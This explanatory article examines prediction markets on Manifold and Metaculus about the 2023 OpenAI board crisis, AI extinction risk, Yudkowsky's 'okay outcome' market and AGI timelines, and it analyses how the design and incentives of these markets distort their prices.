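The board gave almost no explanation for the firing, so Manifold's users tried to supply one. By early December, they had traded about Ṁ1.7 million in the largest market on the reasons for it. Anyone could add an answer, and people often did so without checking for duplicates. For example, "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative" had separate prices. The graph became a tangle of lines that people shared as a joke about how crazy OpenAI was. Alexander thought it instead illustrated that "it's hard to design prediction markets for 'why' questions".

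The creator promised to resolve every true answer as true. This dealt with duplicate answers but also rewarded vague ones, because a broad answer is more likely to be true than a specific one. Someone submitted the board's phrase, that Altman was not consistently candid, and the creator disqualified it. Duplicates also make the prices hard to combine. If traders are 60% sure of one explanation and three people submit it in different words, all three answers can reasonably trade at 60%, for a total of 180%. A reader who doesn't notice the overlap may mistake them for three competing theories.

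Alexander preferred a rival market in which the creator had written a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers whose payouts would sum to Ṁ1. The fixed list kept different wordings of the same explanation from competing and made the leading explanation easy to see. As he understood the rules, a creator who judged that the firing was 90% about removing a director and 10% about a breakthrough in AI could divide the payout in those proportions. A share in the first answer would then pay Ṁ0.90, a gain of Ṁ0.20 for someone who had bought it at Ṁ0.70.

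The design also has drawbacks. If the true explanation is one the creator didn't think of, all the money ends up on "Other", and someone has to start a new market. The prices are also ambiguous. A price of 90% could mean that traders are 90% sure a single cause explains everything, or that they are certain it explains nine-tenths of what happened.

By early December, traders in both markets favored the same explanation, that Altman had tried to manipulate the board into removing one of its members, Helen Toner. Toner, a Georgetown University researcher, had co-written a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report that the writer Gwern excerpted in the comments on *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, Altman approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting the idea. Someone familiar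 with Altman's side of the story said he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

Traders had help from The New York Times, which reported the dispute between Altman and Toner on 21 November. Even after press coverage, the answer that Altman had reprimanded Toner in an email to staff was at one point at only 23%. Traders did better at rejecting the theory, reported by Reuters, that the firing was prompted by a breakthrough called Q*, a model that had learned to do some mathematics. Manifold's prices in December implied that Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the board's decision.

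Later evidence supports the Toner story, but only as part of the explanation. In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that senior employees had complained to the board about Altman's treatment of staff, which Gwern noted was separate from the dispute over Toner. In May 2024 Toner told an interviewer that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation (Fortune, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, traces the directors' distrust to the winter of 2022. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had not acted sooner because most of the board was friendly to Altman until several directors left. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*,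 thezvi concludes from the deposition that the firing was mostly about dishonesty and management, not AI safety.

In May 2026, several of the participants testified in person or on video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, quote Toner as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati, asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by late 2023, said "Not always". Altman rejected these descriptions, and another OpenAI official testified that Altman had always been honest with him. The jury threw out the case because Musk had sued too late, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, and did not settle whether Altman had been honest.

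The big market's creator had removed the answer that Altman was not consistently candid because it was too vague, but that answer fits the later testimony better than any single incident does. The market's question could also be read two ways. The quarrel over Toner helps explain why the directors acted in November, while Sutskever's memo explains why they wanted Altman gone at all. The witnesses gave no percentages, so a creator dividing the payout in the rival market would have to decide how much credit each explanation deserves.

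The board's motives were hard to judge even with detailed rules. Traders in one market bet on whether information would emerge by mid-2024 that the board had removed Altman over "personal, non-AI issues". Using his influence to get someone fired would count as YES, but keeping secrets to manipulate the board into decisions he wanted would not. The attempt to remove Toner, as some directors described it, arguably fits both descriptions. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished a review for OpenAI, which found that trust had been lost and that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as quoted in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. Somebody still had to interpret these findings to resolve the market. A user gave the AI model Claude 3 Opus the market's rules, a news report on the review and the traders' arguments,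 and asked it to judge. *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) records that the model favored NO by about 80% to 20%.

Some of these questions have stayed open for years. *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI* asks whether a Reddit user's account, in which the outside directors made a sensible tactical move and got what they wanted, was broadly accurate. In February 2026 the market was at 26%, with 18 traders and a closing date in 2028. One trader, Jonas Vollmer, thought the theory might be right except for the claim that the board got what it wanted, and asked whether he should bet YES or NO. The creator replied that it depended on which points were wrong and how.

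### What the firing changed

The membership of OpenAI's board was much easier to check. Manifold's *Who will be on OpenAI's board of directors* used the company's own list as it stood on the morning of 18 November 2024. In September 2024, Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers were all priced between 91% and 94%. OpenAI had already announced all four appointments, so the prices mostly reflected the chance that a director would leave. All four were still on the board on 18 November.

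The traders did much worse at predicting new directors. In March 2024 OpenAI appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and one user complained that the market had been particularly bad at predicting them. Another replied that the number of possible candidates was practically endless. A market with an open list of answers shows no probability for a person until someone adds their name.

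Manifold's *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board appear to be politically* was about whether the same people would be independent of Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. This was harder to judge, because a board that never clashes with its chief executive might be under his control or might just agree with him. The creator, who called the question "incredibly fuzzy and subjective", would decide the answer, with a council of moderators as a fallback.

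On Manifold, 526 traders bet on Vollmer's own market, *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* He would resolve it by polling people whose judgment he trusted and taking the majority view on whether the firing had "reduced" or "increased" the risk. He clarified that the market would go ahead even if Altman returned, and that it covered all the events the firing set off.

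Because of the poll, traders had to predict opinions about a world in which the board had not fired Altman. YES bettors argued that the crisis had exposed OpenAI's weak self-governance and would bring more scrutiny from regulators. NO bettors pointed to the technology industry's backlash against effective altruism and thought AI companies would now be warier of putting safety advocates on their boards. The answer depended heavily on what the old board could have achieved by waiting. Some traders thought it could have prepared a better case, while others thought it would slowly have lost control anyway. Alexander found the pessimistic case stronger, but he could imagine Vollmer deciding that the firing had stopped Altman from taking full control of the board.

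Traders also had to guess who would be polled. Vollmer suggested he might survey people at Constellation, a center for AI safety researchers, "or something like that". One trader who sold Ṁ1,213 of NO shares told another that he agreed with the other's analysis but didn't know whom Vollmer would ask. Another trader realized only after betting that "AI risk" might include everyday harms as well as extinction, and that the firing could have made one better and the other worse.

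On 20 September 2024, two months before the market was due to close, the price was 20%, the traders' estimate of the chance that most of Vollmer's chosen respondents would say "reduced". It was not an estimate of the chance that the firing had made AI safer. The market would resolve NO whether 45 out of 100 respondents said "reduced" or none did.

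## Markets on human extinction, Yudkowsky's views and the arrival of AGI

Vollmer could settle his market by asking people what they thought. Hundreds of Manifold's users have bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity, although nobody would be left to ask or pay if it did.

### Betting on extinction

Manifold's market on extinction from any cause before 2030 resolves NO if at least one biological human is alive on 1 January of that year. In comments that appear to date from 2023, a trader called jack wrote that a 14% chance was higher than most forecasts but not absurd, and multiplied together several forecasts from Metaculus:

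1. a 50% chance of a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027;
2. a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that;
3. a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly;
4. a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, kills at least 95%;
5. a 40% chance that humanity dies out after a collapse of that size.

The product is 3.6%. Jack thought the real figure was much higher because the steps are correlated. For example, if weak AGI arrives early, superintelligence probably will too. But the steps don't match exactly, since a transition can go badly without killing a tenth of humanity. Jack also acknowledged that Metaculus's direct forecast of extinction by 2100 was only 1.4%. Another trader replied that even a nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone, and thought superintelligence was more of a danger in a few decades than in the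 next seven years.

*Markets by Metastable* puts "Eliezer's AI doom market" at 21% on 27 September 2023 but doesn't specify which market that was. The largest extinction market with a recent price is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. It had 814 traders and stood at 14% in June 2026, according to *Markets by James Dillard*.

These prices are poor estimates of the risk. Traders who buy YES can't collect if they are right, because they will be dead. Traders who buy NO can collect, but only after a long wait. With YES at 14%, a NO share in the 2100 market costs Ṁ0.86 and pays Ṁ1, a gain of about 16%, or 0.2% a year over some 74 years. Even someone certain that humanity will survive could do better by betting on almost anything that resolves next month. At the same price in mid-2023, NO on the 2030 market would have returned about 2.3% a year.

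Traders can also profit by selling before the market resolves, for example by buying YES at 14% and selling at 20% after alarming news. But this rewards them for predicting what other traders will think rather than whether humanity will survive. One reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls".

In June 2022, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently from Manifold's team, wrote that long-term markets can be inaccurate because it isn't worth locking up money for ten years, and suggested loans as a possible remedy. Manifold later lent traders back part of their stakes without interest. The creator of a market with a 2030 deadline argued that these loans made extinction less of a problem for prices than it seemed. The creator reasoned that most people expected to be alive in 2030 and would bet as usual, while anyone who knew the world was ending could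 bet on later questions with borrowed mana and never repay it.

The loans reduced the mana tied up in holding NO. If Manifold lent back half of the Ṁ0.86, the same gain would come to about 0.4% a year on the rest. But the loans didn't help anyone who bought YES, who still couldn't collect after an extinction. Someone who expected extinction would do better to spend free credit on questions that pay out before it happens.

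Jack also noticed that the market on extinction from any cause before 2030 was priced below the one on extinction from AI alone. If both markets define extinction in the same way, the prices can't both be correct probabilities, because extinction from AI is one kind of extinction. Traders should also be able to profit from the gap. Suppose the first market is at 14% and the second at 17% (an invented figure). A trader buys YES in the first for Ṁ0.14 and NO in the second for Ṁ0.83, spending Ṁ0.97. If humanity survives, the NO share pays Ṁ1. If AI kills everyone, the YES share pays Ṁ1, and if something else does, both pay. The trader would be guaranteed a profit if it were possible to collect after extinction, and such trades would normally close the gap. Here the reward is 3% after several years, so the gap can persist. Jack also blamed the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a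 specific story more likely than a general one that includes it.

Two Metaculus forecasts seem to have the same flaw. *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) was at 1% in October 2025, while *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) shows 2%. Both can be right, because a few thousand survivors would make the second answer yes and the first no. Forecasting on Metaculus doesn't tie up any money, which may be one reason its numbers are lower than Manifold's. But its forecasts may be too low, because nobody there will lose points for wrongly predicting survival.

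Some users looked for related questions that could pay out. In *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders bet on the probability that experts in 2100 will think people in 2023 should have given to AI destroying humanity, or worse, before 2075. The creator promised to poll philosophers, forecasters and any available superintelligences. The price was 38%, but only 17 people had traded, and one asked what would happen if the creator was dead by 2100. Kendiukhov instead asked whether the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would ever claim to be more than 50% or 90% sure that AI would kill everyone within a year. That question can resolve YES while people are still alive, but it measures Yudkowsky's opinion rather than the danger itself.

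### Yudkowsky's market on a good outcome

Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher who has long argued that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In his March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that the pause letter did not go far enough and that governments should stop large training runs even at some risk of nuclear war. Manifold users soon created markets on the reaction. One on whether TIME would retract or denounce the article within two weeks ended at 1%, according to *Markets by tailcalled*. Another, on whether the article and the pause letter would marginalize safety concerns among people building AI, ended at 3%.

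Yudkowsky also ran his own Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, on what the reason for such an outcome would be. He counted an outcome as okay only if existing people did not die or suffer some other awful fate, and the future contained at least 20% of the value of the best possible outcome. By the best outcome he meant one in which AI correctly carried out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, an idea he calls coherent extrapolated volition.

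Readers on LessWrong questioned the 20% threshold. One asked why a far smaller share of the universe's resources shouldn't count as okay, since it would still feel like unimaginable wealth to anyone alive today. Yudkowsky answered that the threshold was arbitrary and reflected what he would settle for. The high threshold affects the prices. One trader pointed out that answer L, in which civilization collapses and a wiser one replaces it, might waste too much time to reach 20%.

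Yudkowsky wrote fifteen answers, lettered A to O, and later copies of the page also have one for something wonderful that the others don't describe. Each price is conditional on an okay outcome. If answer J is at 19% and a reader thinks an okay outcome has a 10% chance, there is about a 2% chance that things turn out okay because of J.

This condition also makes the market less vulnerable to the incentive problem than the extinction markets. A trader complained that "you can't collect if you're dead", but existing people survive an okay outcome by definition, so the winners could in principle collect. They would have to wait longer, though, because the market closes in 2200. One trader offered to buy out the position of another, called Krantz, so that he could use the mana on "things that resolve sooner". Krantz refused, saying he mainly wanted to convey information to people who could influence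 research.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to be impressed by the length of his list, because people assign more total probability to a possibility when someone breaks it into many parts and leaves the alternative whole. He had written fifteen stories about how things might go well and no matching list of disasters, but "Reality need not actually allocate more total probability" to the good outcomes. The market's answers share a fixed 100%, so a longer list can't raise their total. It can still draw probability away from the catch-all answer and make an okay outcome seem likelier to readers. One answer parodied the mistake, and traders at one point gave it 3%.

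The table compares prices discussed on LessWrong soon after the market opened in 2023 with prices in two later copies of the market's page. The first copy, probably from the second half of 2025 or early 2026, shows 559 traders, and the second, from February 2026, shows 593.

| Reason for an okay outcome | Early 2023 | 559 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Training AI on human data and rewarding kindness just works | 9% | 17% | 19% |
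| I. Progress is slow enough to fix problems safely as they appear | – | 8% | 18% |
| Something else | about 22% | 8% | 16% |
| C. Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks | – | 15% | 9% |
| M. AI does the alignment research | 8% | 13% | 9% |
| A. The world agrees to hold off building powerful AGI | – | 7% | 3% |
| H. Competing AGIs keep each other in check | 2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

J's price doubled between 2023 and 2026, which fits the greater success of chatbots trained in roughly this way. The change between the two later copies calls for more caution, because answer I's price more than doubled while total trading rose only from about Ṁ360,000 to Ṁ370,000, a difference worth roughly $100 at the 2023 exchange rate. One trader reported raising the price of answer E, in which an AI's strange goals happen to produce a happy universe, from 1% to 8% by buying it.

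In the LessWrong discussion, a reader sorted the answers by what people would have to do to make them happen. Excluding the catch-all, the reader judged that 74% of the probability was on scenarios that relied mostly on luck. By this reading, traders thought that if AI went well, it would mostly be because the problem was easier than Yudkowsky believed. Another participant objected that the list had too few scenarios in which AGI turned out to be less powerful than expected, and suspected that people who bet on such a market already had strong opinions about AI risk.

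A version with user-written answers, also called *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, had "We create a truth economy" as its leading answer in July 2025, at 15%, with a link to a market by Krantz. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was second at 14%, and a long insult to Yudkowsky's reasoning was third. Serious proposals, such as AIs having weak and roughly humanlike goals, ranked lower. Because the market had no prospect of resolving, a few determined traders could use it to advertise or joke at little risk. Traders in a separate market put the chance that Yudkowsky's original would eventually resolve N/A at 29%.

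*Markets by Alana* lists a 15% chance, as of June 2026, that by the end of the year some AI model would impress Yudkowsky and convince him that it might be very helpful for alignment research.

### When AGI would arrive

In January 2024, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) found that forecasts on the sites it knew of suggested human-level AI would arrive between 2031 and 2038. It listed two Manifold markets on the year of arrival, both with relatively few bettors. It warned that extinction could distort these markets, since anyone who expects AGI to kill everyone has little reason to bet on an early date.

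Manifold used its market *AGI When?* to set the countdown clock on its AI page. The market resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a demanding Turing test. Judges converse with an AI and with humans and must make a serious attempt to tell them apart, while the humans must try to show that they are human. The rules draw on a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett and on a wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029.

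Traders disagreed about whether this was a good test of AGI. One thought only an AGI could pass. Others replied that developers train their models to be honest and well behaved, so an AI smarter than any human might fail because it wouldn't lie convincingly. In a 2025 experiment, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, and one trader bought Ṁ150 of YES on an early date in response. But the conversations lasted five minutes, while the market's rules call for hours of questioning.

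| Copy of the page | Total trading | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, about autumn 2024 | Ṁ650,000 | 2032 |
| Manifold, April 2025 | Ṁ970,000 | 2031 |
| Manifold, May 2025 | Ṁ980,000 | 2034 |
| Manifold, March 2026 | Ṁ1.1 million | 2036 |
| Manifold, March 2026 | Ṁ1.1 million | 2038 |

The two March 2026 copies were stored on the same day. Another copy shows 2046. It must be later than May 2025, because total trading had reached Ṁ1.1 million. These jumps are too large to be changes in informed opinion. One trader had complained early on that this type of market had no limit orders and that a single person could move the date a long way. At one point 2043 was three times as likely as 2042 or 2044, which the trader called "nonsense".

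Manifold's method of calculating the date adds to the problem. It averages the years, weighting each by its price, instead of finding the year by which AGI is as likely as not. When the page showed 2031, one trader added up the prices and found a 62% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. Distant years strongly affect the average, so moving 5 percentage points from 2028 to 2049 makes the date a year later. Traders also treated 2049 as "2049 or later", which makes the average too early if AGI takes much longer.

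*Markets by Daniel Reeves* lists another market, on the Kurzweil and Kapor wager itself, which had 985 traders and stood at 54% in June 2026. This is hard to reconcile with an expected year of 2038. If there is a 54% chance of an AI passing by the end of 2029, the average can reach 2038 only if nearly all of that chance falls in 2029 and nearly all of the rest in 2049. The prices come from different months and the wager could end with one man conceding, but the market with more direct terms is probably the better guide to what traders believed.

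Manifold had a series of yes/no markets, apparently open by the end of 2023, on whether AGI would arrive before each successive year. *Forecasting AGI*, apparently written in early 2025, reported that Manifold gave about an even chance of AGI before 2028. By May 2026, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15%, and in April *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 29%. In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold's traders considered AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

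Traders therefore seem to have moved their dates later even as AI improved quickly, but the question changed too. The creator of the yes/no series deleted their account, and a user on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* proposed using the Turing-test market to settle the whole series. In November 2025 a moderator instead tied the series to *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, whose creator called its definition "a work in progress". He said AI kept gaining abilities he had once thought would require AGI, such as explaining jokes and solving hard mathematics problems, and he wanted to avoid a YES on a technicality. If people require more of AGI as models improve, the expected date can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic about progress.

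### Predictions that came due

Forecasts on shorter-term AI questions can at least be checked, and they showed some skill. Astral Codex Ten reported in April 2023 that Metaculus's AI forecasts had earned a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.160, compared with 0.248 for a forecast based on little more than how often such questions resolved yes. That was a smaller advantage than on most subjects.

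Traders were probably too early on GPT-5. When Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training it, the market probability of a release fell, but Scott Alexander took the remaining probability to mean that forecasters "don't expect them to take too long a break". The model came out in August 2025. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Apr 2024?* belongs to a series with monthly deadlines, and all fifteen markets from February 2024 to April 2025 resolved NO.

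The traders did better closer to the release. In April 2025 they gave GPT-5 a 46% chance of being released before August and a 70% chance before September, which implied a 24% chance for August itself. That made August the most likely month, since their prices implied a lower chance for every earlier month and 20% for September and October combined.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Those who had bet against AI winning gold by the end of that year were wrong. Metastable lists a related market on whether the trading firm XTX Markets will award the grand prize in its AI Olympiad competition before 2030. It stood at 85% in June 2026, with only nine traders.

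The market on whether a language model "strongly surpasses" ChatGPT by the end of 2024 drew 769 traders and resolved NO. The rules required a competitor to beat every OpenAI model, including future ones, so each improvement by OpenAI made YES less likely. People who bet YES expected a competitor to pull ahead too early, but they did not necessarily overestimate AI progress in general. The creator also called popularity "arguably most important" among the tests, so a much better model with few users could have struggled to win against the company that already had the most.

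Optimists about AI's economic impact were also too early. Manifold's *Will AI have a sudden trillion+ dollar impact* had a deadline at the end of 2023. Its creator, who had bet YES himself, used a trillion dollars as shorthand for "obviously life-changing for normal people". Virtual assistants better than well-paid humans would have counted, as would widespread self-driving cars. For a YES resolution, friends and family who paid no attention to AI also had to be extremely aware of the change.

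At the deadline, the creator thought ChatGPT was the closest candidate and asked whether OpenAI reaching a trillion-dollar valuation would have been enough. A trader said it would not, because a company's valuation includes profits investors expect many years later, while the market was about people's lives in 2023. The market resolved NO in January 2024.

A slower version of the question is still open. In *Markets by Scott Alexander*, Alexander asks whether by 2028 there will be a visible break in American output, productivity or unemployment trends that most economists attribute directly to AI. The price was 42% in June 2026, with 618 traders.

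Another open market is on whether people will seem to be handling the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously by the end of 2026. Its creator, tailcalled, was encouraged when OpenAI and DeepMind published plans for managing extreme risks, and wondered whether this was a turning point. Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* resolves YES only if leading companies treat the risk as a central concern and the world makes progress on stopping anyone who might build dangerous AI alone. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic, must also change his mind or lose his influence at the company. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, which arguably meets that condition without anyone taking the risk more seriously.

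The market's price was 23% in an older copy of the page and 14% in June 2026, when it had 47 traders. Tailcalled had warned traders that the question was very subjective and that he would resolve it in "opinionated ways". He would listen to safety researchers who thought the world was still doing too little, but he did not need Yudkowsky to agree.
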